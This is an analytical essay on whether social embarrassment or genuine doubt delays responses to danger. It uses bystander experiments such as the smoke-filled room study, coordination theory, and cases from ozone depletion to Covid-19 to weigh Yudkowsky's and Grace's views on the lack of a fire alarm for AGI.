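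Watching other people is less promising than watching the haze, because they may be watching others too. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains why this leads to too much delay. The first person to move gives everyone else useful information and gets nothing in return. If all the worried people planned to wait a minute, none would learn anything during that minute, so each would do better to go at once. But if all of them planned to go at once, each would gain by waiting briefly to count how many went.

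People with better information have less to gain from waiting, so they tend to move first. In a 1997 model by Zhang, nobody knows who is best informed. Everyone waits until that person acts, and then all the others follow immediately. They follow because they have learned what the best-informed person thinks, but an observer who saw a long wait and then a rush might well think they had received permission. An alarm could set off the same rush by giving people better information than any of them had.

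Option value is greatest when a decision is hard to reverse. This favours leaving an office early, since someone who leaves can come back in five minutes, but someone who stays too long in a fire may not get another chance to leave. Moving patients out of an intensive care unit is dangerous and hard to undo, so staff there have a much better case for checking first.

Waiting is also hard to defend if no decisive evidence will come in time, and Yudkowsky argues that none will for AGI. Even reasonable doubts about AI justify delay only if forecasters can expect to learn something that would change what they do while there is still time to act.

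As a room fills with smoke, people learn less about whether something is wrong with each extra minute they wait, and waiting becomes more dangerous. People still sitting there after several minutes may be badly misreading their companions. If they aren't, they must be staying for some reason other than to learn more.

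## What the smoke-filled room experiment shows

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence that hesitation is social is the smoke experiment, which Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968 as *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. The experiment leaves little doubt that being with others makes people less likely to respond to smoke. The reason is much less clear, and Latané and Darley's explanation differs from Yudkowsky's.

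### Six minutes in a waiting room

The subjects were male students at Columbia University who had come for an interview about life at an urban university. While they filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, white smoke began to puff from a small vent in the wall. It kept coming until it was hard to see across the room. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror to see whether anyone would report it, and ended the trial after six minutes if nobody had.

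Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 reported the smoke, or 75 per cent. Ten others each sat with two actors who noticed the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the fumes away, but stayed where they were. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three students, with no actors. Somebody reported the smoke in only three of these groups, or 38 per cent.

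A group of three ought to do better than one person, because any of the three could report the smoke. If each had acted as he would have alone, the chance of at least one report would have been

1 − (1 − 0.75)³ = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98

so about 98 per cent of groups should have responded.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though eight groups is a tiny sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lone students' reporting rate runs from about 53 to 90 per cent. Even if the true rate were 53 per cent, students acting independently would produce a report in about 90 per cent of groups, and the chance of a report in three or fewer of eight groups would be about 1 in 2,000.

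Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, gives a formula for working backwards from the groups to their members. Applied to the smoke experiment, it gives

1 − (1 − 0.375)^(1/3) ≈ 0.145

Each student in a group of three therefore behaved as if he had about a 14.5 per cent chance of reporting the smoke. That is close to the 10 per cent for students beside actors told to look calm, so ordinary strangers inhibited one another almost as much as the actors did.

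Hoping that someone else would report the smoke cannot easily explain why groups of three so often failed to report it. In the volunteer's dilemma, three people would fail this often only if reporting were about 73 per cent as bad for each of them as leaving the smoke unreported. Slowness to notice the smoke cannot explain the failures either. Students in company typically took about 20 seconds to notice it, compared with about 5 for students alone, but they then had more than five minutes to report it.

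### Steam, smog and truth gas

In interviews afterwards, students who had reported the smoke said they had not been sure it was a fire but had thought it strange enough to check. Those who had stayed had also been unsure what it was, but said they had decided it was not a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, several thought it was smog meant to simulate a city, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all of them said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

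Latané and Darley concluded that students judged the smoke harmless because the others stayed passive. They thought embarrassment played a part earlier, while people were still working out what was happening. People try to look composed in public, so each of them sees only composed faces and infers that nothing is wrong.

Yudkowsky describes the calm faces and sidelong glances much as Latané and Darley do, but he explains differently why a student stays in the room. In his account, the student still suspects a fire but stays because the others might think him foolish, while in theirs he stays because he no longer thinks there is a fire. An alarm would help in both cases, but in Latané and Darley's account it would work by correcting a mistake about the danger, as the information objection holds.

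The interviews favour Latané and Darley, but only slightly, because a student who has just sat through six minutes of smoke will not want to admit that he thought the building was on fire and was too shy to mention it. But a student who only wanted a respectable excuse would probably have said it was steam. "Truth gas" sounds more like an honest guess from someone who knew he was in a psychology building. As Grace points out, the students who doubted that it was smoke were also correct.

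### Clearer emergencies and different companions

If company affects people by making them misread a situation, it should have no effect when the situation is unmistakable. Russell Clark and Larry Word tested this in *Why Don't Bystanders Help? Because of Ambiguity?* (1972). Their subjects overheard a maintenance man fall in a nearby room. When he cried out in pain, everyone helped, whether or not they had company. Without the cry, the emergency was ambiguous, and groups helped less.

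This fits Latané and Darley's explanation well, but it also fits Yudkowsky's, since nobody looks foolish for running to help a man who is crying out in pain.

In another experiment, 81 per cent of college students helped an apparently injured workman who called for help, but only 29 per cent helped when he just groaned. Differences in how much pain the students thought he was in could not explain the gap. A call for help therefore seems to prompt people to act without making them think the injury is worse. People may learn from the call what to do, or feel surer that the victim wants their help, and a fire alarm might work in either way.

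Darley, Teger and Lewis (1973), in *Do Groups Always Inhibit Individuals' Responses to Potential Emergencies?*, varied whether pairs of people could see each other's faces when they heard a crash. Pairs who sat face to face responded almost as often as people who were alone, while pairs who could not see each other's reactions responded much less often. A crash startles people before they can compose themselves, so someone sitting opposite can see how alarmed they are. Smoke that builds up slowly gives people time to hide their alarm, which may be why the presence of others reduced responses so much more in the waiting room.

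If people simply disliked being watched, the pairs who sat face to face should have responded least, but they didn't. This counts against stage fright as the main explanation, but not against Yudkowsky's version, in which people worry that the others don't share their alarm. Seeing a companion jump would relieve that worry, and it would also be evidence that something serious had happened.

In *Effect of Increased Responsibility on Bystander Intervention* (1973), Ross and Braband paired people with a companion who appeared to be blind. His failure to react did not inhibit people when odourless smoke came into the room, which he could not have known about, but it did when the emergency was a scream, which he could hear. People therefore seem to treat a companion's calm as a sign of safety only when the companion could have perceived the danger.

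The result with the blind companion is less decisive than it looks, because he also made a poor audience. He did not know there was smoke, so he had no reason to think that a person leaving the room was frightened. He also could not report the smoke, which left the responsibility with the subject. Still, a person who always dreaded acting in front of others would have hesitated in both emergencies.

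The cleanest way to separate the explanations is to let some people see a bystander who cannot see them, and let others be seen by a bystander they cannot see. Latané and Darley did this with cameras and television screens in *Help in a Crisis* (1976). People helped most often when they were alone, and least often when they and a passive bystander could see each other. The results were intermediate when they could only see him or only be seen by him. People who could only see the bystander had no reason to feel embarrassed in front of him, and people who could only be seen got no evidence from him about the danger. So both explanations appear to be partly right, at least for helping a victim.

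### A seizure over the intercom

Being in a group can also inhibit people who cannot see the others and so cannot misread their calm. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss their personal problems over an intercom. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. All the voices except the subject's were recordings. The experimenter had promised not to listen, and only one microphone worked at a time, so the subject could not know what anyone else was doing.

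The paper opens with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which 38 neighbours supposedly watched without doing anything. Manning, Levine and Collins later found no evidence for this story (*The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, 2007), but the experiment does not depend on it.

| Others the subject thought could hear | Subjects | Reported before the victim was cut off | Average time to respond |
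|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought they alone had heard the seizure eventually reported it. Of those who thought four others had heard it, 62 per cent did so within the six minutes allowed.

For the victim, the greater number of bystanders almost exactly makes up for the lower chance that each will help. With five people who each have a 31 per cent chance of reporting by the time the victim is cut off, the chance that at least one does is

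1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 0.84

If two bystanders each have a 62 per cent chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is about 86 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a lone bystander. Help would have come more slowly with five bystanders, however. Darley and Latané calculate that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one bystander had about an even chance of having received help, while a victim with five had no chance.

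In the smoky room, by contrast, a group of three was only half as likely to respond as one person. Being able to see one another seems to have made people less likely to respond. Stalder's reanalysis of older studies supports this. In studies where people knew about other bystanders but could not see them, the estimated chance that somebody would help averaged 89 per cent for groups and 82 per cent for individuals. In studies of real groups whose members could see or talk to one another, somebody helped in 51 per cent of pairs and 49 per cent of threes, while 61 per cent of people alone helped. Stalder cautions that the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways.

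Unlike the students in the smoke-filled room, few of the students who did not report the seizure seemed to have persuaded themselves that all was well. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping but were torn between guilt at doing nothing and fear of overreacting and looking foolish, ruining the experiment, and spoiling the anonymity that the researcher had said was important.

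This is closer to Yudkowsky's description of people who suspect an emergency but hold back for fear of looking foolish. But the students' answers were mostly about uncertainty. Of the 65 who completed a checklist of possible thoughts, 26 ticked that they didn't know exactly what was happening, 20 that it must be a fake, and 18 that they didn't know what to do. These answers did not differ significantly between the conditions, so they cannot explain why larger groups did worse.

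Students who believed others were listening said they had been aware of them, but that this had not affected what they did. The table shows that it had a large effect. This discrepancy is the strongest support for Yudkowsky's claim that people misunderstand their own hesitation. It doesn't identify the motive the students overlooked, which might have been embarrassment or a reasonable hope that someone else was already getting help.

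A companion's medical training might help distinguish these, since a sensible person has more reason to leave a seizure to someone with emergency experience. Darley and Latané found no sign of this, but only five of their subjects heard a companion claim such experience. *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency* (Schwartz and Clausen, 1970) reports a larger follow-up with 179 students. Women were slower to help when others were present, and slower still when one of them was medically competent. The presence of others did not significantly slow the men. At least some hesitation in company may therefore be deference to someone who seems better able to help.

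### Dangerous emergencies and street fights

Later research confirms that people respond less often when others are present, at least in experiments. Barleben and O'Mahony report in *Bystander Effect* that a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida found that people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 per cent of people who were alone helped, compared with less than 53 per cent of those in groups.

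*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of bystanders reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect compared with the drop from 75 to 10 per cent in the smoky room. The effect was smaller when people saw the situation as dangerous, when the other bystanders were ordinary participants rather than passive actors, and when they were not strangers. The smoke experiment's condition with two actors is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary colleagues would inhibit one another.

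Fischer and colleagues think the effect shrinks in dangerous emergencies because people recognise them sooner and more clearly, which makes them more agitated and readier to help. But they also found a smaller effect when the risks of stepping in were physical than when they were not. Embarrassment is a non-physical risk, so the permission claim also predicts this difference. Since physical risks tend to go with obvious danger, it is hard to tell whether the clarity of the danger or the kind of risk matters.

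Peter Fischer had earlier varied the danger within a single experiment, which the British Psychological Society summarised. Participants watched a man become aggressive towards a woman, and could go and help her. When the man was small and thin, 50 per cent of those who were alone went to help, but only 6 per cent of those beside a companion who shrugged and said they didn't want to get involved. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. The companion behaved the same way each time, but greatly reduced helping only when the attacker was small. A frightening attacker makes the need for help obvious, but he also makes it hard to mock someone for helping, and people may want company when they confront him.

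These results affect how far the waiting-room findings generalise. Smoke can kill everyone in a building, but a wisp from a vent does not look dangerous at first, so the experiment concerns a serious danger that people do not recognise as serious. The effect of company should weaken as the signs become harder to explain away, but most groups in the waiting room had still not responded when the smoke was thick enough to make people cough.

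Outside the laboratory, Richard Philpot and his team studied security-camera videos of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Somebody intervened in about 91 per cent of them, but that is compatible with a good deal of inhibition. If ten people watch a fight and each has only a 21 per cent chance of intervening, somebody will intervene about 91 per cent of the time. The videos also don't show what the same people would have done alone, and a fight is less ambiguous than a room filling with smoke.

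The evidence from the smoke experiment itself is more limited than its fame suggests. Barleben and O'Mahony's chapter on attempts to replicate the bystander effect describes studies that test the general idea in new settings, such as whether Manchester United fans help an injured jogger in a rival team's shirt. It names no direct replication of the smoke experiment. Ross and Braband also used smoke, but they changed the companion. Filmed recreations exist, including the one in Gizmodo's *Watch People Try To Act Cool In A Room Filling With Smoke*, but a film-maker can choose which subjects to show. The finding that company inhibits people is secure because many other experiments support it, but the exact percentages for smoke come from 58 students at one university.

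### Whether people are afraid of looking afraid

Grace tentatively grants that there is a fear of embarrassment, which she calls "fear shame", but she raises doubts about how much of it the smoke experiment supports.

The experiment does not show whether the groups were too calm or the lone students too nervous, because it measures only the difference between them and there was no fire. Perhaps people on their own imagine dangers that company helps them dismiss. Someone who hears a creak on the stairs at night, for example, might well judge it better with a friend in the room than alone.

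In the waiting room, however, it is hard to argue that the lone students overreacted. Reporting the smoke took only a short walk and a brief conversation, which was worth doing even if the chance of a fire was low. If anything, the quarter of them who stayed were too calm. So the groups were probably making a mistake, but this conclusion depends on how easy it was to check. It doesn't follow that being with others makes people too relaxed about every danger.

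Grace also questions whether the inhibition has anything to do with fear. To report the smoke, a student had to stop his task, stand up in front of strangers and go looking for a researcher. A shy person might avoid doing that whatever the reason for it. The seizure experiment also found inhibition, although the act there was helping somebody else, which shows concern more than cowardice. Stalder reports studies in which the more people received a request for help by email or over the internet, the less likely each was to respond, although nobody was watching and there was nothing to be afraid of.

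Yudkowsky could accept this and keep most of his view. If people dislike any conspicuous act, an alarm still helps by making it ordinary to get up and leave. But it would do this by giving everybody something to do together, so other interruptions should work nearly as well. Researchers could check by giving a group in a smoky room a harmless reason to go into the corridor, such as a telephone ringing there. If people went out readily and then mentioned the smoke, they had been reluctant to get up rather than to admit fear.

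Grace is also concerned about how widely the idea applies. If shame suppresses caution in general, then people should suspect their relaxed attitudes to soil loss, nanotechnology, chemicals in paint and spiders as well as to AI. The hypothesis doesn't help identify which of these deserve more worry. She also observes that many people openly hold fears that others judge harshly, and that many of these fears rest on very poor evidence. Shame evidently fails to silence many people, though those who stay quiet are harder to count.

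The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that people misreport their motives, as the seizure experiment shows, so the students who called the smoke steam may have made up that reason afterwards. But a student could have sincerely thought the smoke was steam even if he was wrong about why he thought so. He might have thought so only because two strangers looked unconcerned, without noticing their influence on him.

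The rational doubt objection therefore partly succeeds. The doubt may well have been real, and it would have been reasonable if the others' calm had reflected their own judgement of the smoke. But the actors were following instructions, and the ordinary students may have been hiding their worry or waiting to see what the others did. The risk ratings in Kinateder and Warren's experiment are also still hard to reconcile with an explanation based on doubt.

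Giving students a private way to report the smoke would separate the two explanations better than any interview. Suppose each student could call the researcher by pressing a silent button under the table, unseen by the others. Students who suspected a fire but feared looking foolish should press it about as often in company as alone, while those who had concluded from their companions' faces that the smoke was steam would not press it. The researcher could tell each student that the others had no buttons, so that no one would rely on someone else to report the smoke.

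## The objection that action rarely waits for common knowledge

Latané and Darley stopped each trial after six minutes, but societies usually have years to respond to a danger, and people talk about it during that time. Grace thinks this talk does most of what Yudkowsky expects an alarm to do. She thinks there is seldom a moment when everyone knows that everyone accepts a danger, and that people seldom need one to act.

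### How concern spreads without an alarm

Grace describes what she thinks usually happens when a group smells smoke. Someone casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and says it might be smoke. A third frowns and goes to look, and a fourth remembers the dry grass in the next room. Each remark reveals slightly more worry than the last, and each speaker can see how the others react before saying more.

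She gives two examples from her own life. At about 3am, her boyfriend came to her door to ask whether she could smell smoke. She had already checked the house and found that people on Twitter could smell it too, so he went to bed. He had sought her out to talk about the smoke, which is odd if company mainly makes people hide their worries. Another time, she and some colleagues were in a square in a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. The group remarked on it, joked about it and changed the subject, but she stayed worried and quietly looked it up on her phone.

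Yudkowsky could cite the second story as a case of pluralistic ignorance, and Grace agrees that it shows some embarrassment. But she suspects the group was also exchanging information. People who joked about bombs and heard only jokes in reply became less worried, and a serious reply might have made them more worried.

Embarrassment slows this process, because people disguise their first reports as jokes, which are easy to ignore. But some people are more worried than others, or care less about ridicule, and they speak first. The rest may judge them but also learn from them. In the quiet room example, each departure raises both q, the chance of a fire, and p, the chance that the others think leaving is reasonable, so each person needs less courage to leave than the one before.

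The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of such chains in 1978, with a riot as his example. Suppose 100 people are in a room. One will leave even if nobody else has, one after one other person has, one after two others have, and so on up to 99. The first departure prompts the second, the second prompts the third, and soon the room is empty, without any public signal that leaving is acceptable. Now suppose the person who would have left second waits for two others to leave instead. The first person leaves alone and the other 99 stay, although the group is barely less nervous than before.

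The model supports Grace's main point, that a room can empty without common knowledge. It gives less support to her claim that social pressure only slows people down, because a single gap stops the chain completely. A bell that raised p for everyone could close the gap.

Her best answer is that people don't all sit in one room, so concern can start in many places and a single missing link does less harm. She suggests that if 500 people heard an alarm in a hundred rooms of five, some groups would manage to leave, and others might see them and follow. People can also mention a worry to a partner first, then to a few friends, and only later to a crowd.

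Those who have already acted can also become a group with its own standards. Many people loudly express fears that outsiders mock, and Grace thinks they do so because their own side approves. Speaking up takes little courage within the group. But outsiders may see the fear as a sign of belonging to the other side, and resist it for that reason. She thinks this happened with climate change and, to her surprise, with Covid-19.

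Grace and Yudkowsky also give different advice. Yudkowsky tells people who are unsure to act now, because no clearer moment will come. Grace thinks they should keep following the evidence, allow for a bias towards looking calm, and decide for themselves when that evidence is strong enough. She argues that someone in a society of flat-earthers who thinks the world might be round shouldn't adopt that belief just because no event will ever make it respectable.

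### Whether company makes action more worthwhile

Many precautions are worth taking whatever other people do. If a household stores water before a storm, common knowledge of the danger can spare it embarrassment but doesn't make the water more useful. Other precautions depend on what others do. A laboratory that pauses a risky line of research may lose the discovery to a rival unless the rival pauses too. The bakers who needed a butcher were in the same position.

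Even people who want a joint effort to succeed may not become keener to take part when they hear that others are joining. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and offered them money for accurately guessing how many others did. Seventeen per cent planned to go, and the day before the march the researchers told this to a random two thirds of the 1,234 students in the experiment. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone.

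| Student's earlier guess | Marched, if not told the figure | Marched, if told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Above 17% | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Students who had guessed too low raised their forecast of how many fellow students would march, and their own turnout fell from 10 in 288 to 8 in 585. Students who had guessed too high lowered their forecast, and their turnout rose from 1 in 113 to 18 in 248. Only 37 students marched in the whole experiment. The rise is unlikely to be chance, but the fall is statistically borderline.

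Cantoni and colleagues found some evidence for three explanations. Students may have relied on others to march. They thought a bigger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. And some may have wanted to prove their commitment, which they could do better by joining a small march than a large one. Among the marchers, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they expected had friends with more extreme views.

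The march was a yearly event in a long movement, in a city whose government still protected basic rights of assembly and speech. Cantoni and colleagues think people may want company more in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or be crushed. The students learned the figure privately, so the experiment does not compare shared knowledge with common knowledge. It tests the simpler assumption that people become more willing to act when they learn that others will, and these students became less willing. People in a smoky room have different motives, since hardly anyone leaves to prove a commitment.

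### How much agreement coordination needs

Where people do depend on one another, game theorists have a weaker standard than common knowledge, called common p-belief. Someone "p-believes" a claim if they think its probability is at least p. The claim is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, credits the idea to a 1989 paper by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet.

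For example, suppose two colleagues want to complain to their manager about a blocked fire exit. If both speak up, each gains 1 unit. If only one does, that person loses 3. If r is the chance that the other will speak, it is worth speaking when

r − 3(1 − r) > 0

so r must be above three quarters. A crackling loudspeaker then announces that the manager will hear complaints at noon. Anyone who hears it can be 95 per cent sure that the other person heard it too.

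Suppose both hear the announcement. Each is then 95 per cent sure that both heard it. Anyone who hears it will reason in the same way, so each is also 95 per cent sure that both are 95 per cent sure, and the figure stays the same however many layers one adds. They have common 0.95-belief but not common knowledge, because each accepts that the other may have missed the announcement. If both plan to speak up on hearing it, each has good reason to keep to the plan, since 95 per cent is well above 75.

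*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) reports that if a group with a limited set of options could coordinate with common knowledge of its situation, it can nearly always coordinate with common p-belief, as long as p is close enough to 1. People therefore don't have to wait for a sign that nobody could miss or dispute. But a defender of the permission claim could accept this and say that a bell works by producing common p-belief, which it does very well.

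They also warn in their paper that private conversations may not have the same effect. In one example, two generals can win a battle only if the enemy is unprepared and both attack. Attacking alone is disastrous. The first general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends a messenger to tell the second. The second sends back a confirmation, the first confirms receiving it, and so on. Each messenger has a small chance, ε, of getting lost.

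If the generals simply follow orders, the first can attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second whenever a message arrives. That fails only if the first messenger gets lost. But suppose each general decides for himself, and the first hears nothing back. Either his own message went astray or the reply did. The chance that his message never arrived is

1 / (2 − ε)

which is always more than half, so he stays put. The second general can work this out, so he won't attack until he knows that his confirmation arrived. The same reasoning defeats the next confirmation and every later one. If the messengers are reliable enough, the generals never attack, even after a hundred messages have got through.

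One announcement over a crackling loudspeaker can therefore be more useful than many layers of private confirmation. This favours public signals when people stand to lose a lot by acting alone. But real people don't seem to follow the reasoning to the end, since about half of the bakers and butchers took the risk with only shared knowledge.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman doubts that people ever have common knowledge. *Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) describes two perfectly logical game-show contestants, Roman and Columba, who can see each other's faces and a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the mast is too short, loses $100.

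The mast is obviously taller than 100 cm. But people's eyes differ slightly, so if it looks 300 cm tall to Roman, he can't rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it did, she couldn't rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to him. So Roman doesn't know that Columba knows that it looks taller than 298 cm to him. Repeating the step eventually brings the height below 100 cm. With Lederman's more careful figures for eyesight, this takes 37 steps, so the contestants cannot have the endless layers of knowledge that common knowledge requires.

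They should still press their buttons. Lederman explains this by appealing to experience. People walking towards each other on a pavement expect not to collide because people generally avoid collisions, just as experience with other doorknobs usually lets them work one they have never seen before. If he is right, people may leave when a bell rings because they have seen buildings empty when bells rang before, without considering what everybody knows about everybody else.

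He is also sceptical about common p-belief, because the main results in its favour assume that people are commonly certain of other things, such as the payoffs. However, his premise about perception is contested, and some philosophers define common knowledge differently. Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, proposes that a group has it when signals such as eye contact unite its members in a single state of mind, which doesn't require an endless series of beliefs. All this does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only that a bell make people confident about one another's reactions.

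### Ozone before and after the hole

Grace lists several dangers that people took seriously even though, as far as she knows, no single event made it respectable to do so. Ozone depletion is the easiest of these to date. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. At the time, about half of all CFCs went into aerosol products such as hairspray. Most of the dates below come from *Milestones in the History of Ozone*, hosted by the US atmospheric agency NOAA, and from a timeline by the University at Albany.

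| Date | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | Campaigners call for boycotts and bans of CFC aerosols |
| 1976 | The US National Academy of Sciences finds strong support for the hypothesis | |
| March 1977 | | First international meeting on ozone depletion, in Washington |
| March 1978 | | US bans non-essential CFC aerosols; Canada, Norway and Sweden adopt similar bans |
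| October 1982 | Shigeru Chubachi measures unusually low ozone in Antarctica | |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention, without binding cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists publish the discovery of the ozone hole | |
| September 1987 | | Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts |

The American ban came seven years before the paper on the ozone hole. Grace compares the early history to one person smelling smoke, going to look for the fire, and coming back to tell friends, who then worry too. Public signals did help. In Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Showed Humans Could Damage Earth*, the environmental lawyer David Doniger recalls that stories on the three American television networks alarmed people. A report from a national academy is also very useful for a cautious politician to cite. But these signals came over several years, while people were still disputing the science, so any permission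 they gave came gradually.

The early bans were also the easy part, because aerosol makers had other propellants available and some were already switching. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and the CFC market as a whole was expanding again in the 1980s. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) says in its history that estimates of the damage fluctuated widely from year to year, and that some people used this uncertainty to cast doubt on the whole hypothesis. Doubt and commercial interest explain the slow progress better than embarrassment does.

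The ozone hole may itself have been an alarm. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* says that leaders and scientists "sprang into action" after its discovery. Governments had gone eleven years without agreeing on binding international cuts, but they agreed on some a little over two years after the paper reporting the hole. This is the best evidence in this history that a dramatic public event led to action when gradual concern had not.

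But gradually growing concern had already led to diplomatic action before the paper appeared. Kuthunur recounts on the History Channel's website that 28 countries, including most CFC producers, signed the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. The convention gave UNEP the power to begin negotiating a protocol, so diplomats already had a basis for negotiations when the news came.

Nor did everyone recognise the importance of the ozone hole at once. Chubachi reported his low ozone reading at a conference in 1984, but according to NOAA's chronology, scientists recognised its significance only the next year. Scientists were still arguing about the cause when countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Research flights through the hole in August and September 1987 produced the strongest evidence against CFCs, but the results came out after the signing.

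The ozone hole also gave people a lot of information. Ozone loss over Antarctica was far larger than scientists' models had predicted, so it would have worried even a ruler who cared nothing for other people's opinions. The hole may have been an alarm, but it supports the information objection at least as well as it supports the permission claim.

### A public letter about recombinant DNA

Biologists who learned to splice DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s took precautions before anything had gone wrong. In 1971 Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to a plan that could have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment. Scientists at a conference in 1973 agreed to send a letter about the possible hazards of the new techniques. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly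 asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain kinds of experiment. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk.

Grace understands this as an escalation that began with a few worried people and that other scientists opposed until the end, which fits her model almost exactly. It went from a private telephone call to a discussion among colleagues, then to a public request, and then to rules, without anyone waiting for an accident or general agreement.

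Yet the 1974 letter worked partly as an alarm. A scientist who paused alone would have risked losing a discovery to a competitor, so it mattered that everyone in the field could read the same request and assume that the others had read it. Grace's account of gradual concern explains why Berg and his colleagues wrote the letter. Common knowledge, or something close to it, helps explain why many laboratories stopped together and why the pause held.

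This case was unusually favourable because the field was small, many of its leaders knew one another, and the pause was short. A few prominent people could reach nearly everyone whose cooperation they needed, which is seldom possible when a danger involves whole industries or populations.

### Covid-19 and the demand for proof

Responses to Covid-19 varied much more. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency, then its highest formal alert, on 30 January. Italy announced a national lockdown only on 9 March, and Britain only on 23 March. Grace describes waves of concern, with huge differences between individuals and perhaps never anything close to universal agreement.

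The lack of an alarm cannot by itself explain the delay, because the WHO's declaration was official, public and worldwide. But it was the sixth such declaration since 2009, and most people did not know what they were supposed to do. Like the passengers at Monument station who heard only a bell, they had a public signal without instructions. Taiwan had been through the 2003 SARS epidemic, so its officials had better reason to know what a cluster of unexplained pneumonia might mean.

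Two essays from that spring explain the delay differently. The blogger Jacob Falkovich published *Seeing the Smoke* in late February 2020. He gave readers permission to prepare and, in line with Yudkowsky's account, used the smoke experiment to argue that people were not preparing for the pandemic because they did not want to look weird in front of their peers.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took another view in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction*, published that April. He pointed out that even skilled forecasters had underestimated the virus. On 20 February, a group with an excellent record gave only a 3 per cent chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later, but the count did pass 200,000. In his view, the worst mistake journalists and officials made was treating the lack of proof that the virus would spread as a reason not to prepare. He thought the same demand for proof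 had led experts to dismiss face masks.

Falkovich's explanation does not fit the forecasters well. Their reputations depended on accuracy, so they had little reason to feign calm, yet they still thought a large outbreak unlikely, so at least some of the doubt was sincere. But sincere doubt does not justify doing nothing. If a cupboard of supplies costs a household 1 unit and would save it 50 in a pandemic, it is worth buying whenever the chance of a pandemic is above 2 per cent. Someone who believed the chance was 3 per cent and still bought nothing was making Alexander's mistake, was embarrassed, or had not done the calculation.

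Shopping records might help separate these explanations. If people were mainly embarrassed, they should have had food and medicine delivered to their homes, where colleagues could not see, well before they wore masks to work. If they doubted the danger or were waiting for proof, they should have taken private and visible precautions about equally late. Surveys that asked people how probable they thought the danger was could then have separated those who thought the risk tiny from those who thought it serious but unproven.

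Grace's own experience suggests that the social pressure was real but was not always about seeming frightened. She felt embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty respirator when the people around her did not. A friend told her that going without a mask when everyone else had one felt about as hard. The friend cannot have been worried about seeming frightened. Both apparently disliked standing out, and that pressure can favour caution once enough people are cautious.

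Even if concern was always going to spread, the delay mattered a great deal. Suppose infections double every three days. Two weeks of hesitation then multiply them by

2^(14/3) ≈ 25

Whether slow concern is good enough depends on how fast the danger grows. A society that responds to an outbreak two weeks late has not been paralysed, but the outbreak is 25 times as large by then. With the ozone layer, thirteen years passed between a hypothesis and a binding treaty, and there was still time to repair the damage.

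### Late responses and a fair sample of cases

Some commenters on Grace's essay agreed that dangers rarely come with natural alarms, but replied that this may be why societies respond so late. They mentioned Covid-19 and two disasters from 1986, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor accident.

This reply drops the claim that people won't act at all without an alarm, but it keeps most of what matters in Yudkowsky's warning. Grace's view is close to this. She admits that the ordinary process of argument and escalating concern isn't obviously up to the challenge, and she agrees that fear of judgement probably makes it slower than it should be. Much of the remaining dispute is about how late people act and whether an alarm would have made them act sooner.

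Challenger only weakly supports the view that people were waiting for permission, because engineers did speak up. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, recommended against flying because cold could stop the rubber seals from working. They had data from earlier flights, but NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, which resembles the demand for proof that Alexander describes. A rule made in advance, of the kind Grace recommends, might have stopped the launch by forbidding flights below a certain temperature.

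The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April, and the evacuation of Pripyat, the nearby town where its workers lived, began about 36 hours later. Most residents did not know how much radiation there was, unlike people in a smoky room who each pretend to be calm. The officials who knew more had reason to fear their superiors. An alarm that sounded automatically in the town could have helped a great deal, mainly by alerting people to a danger they could not see.

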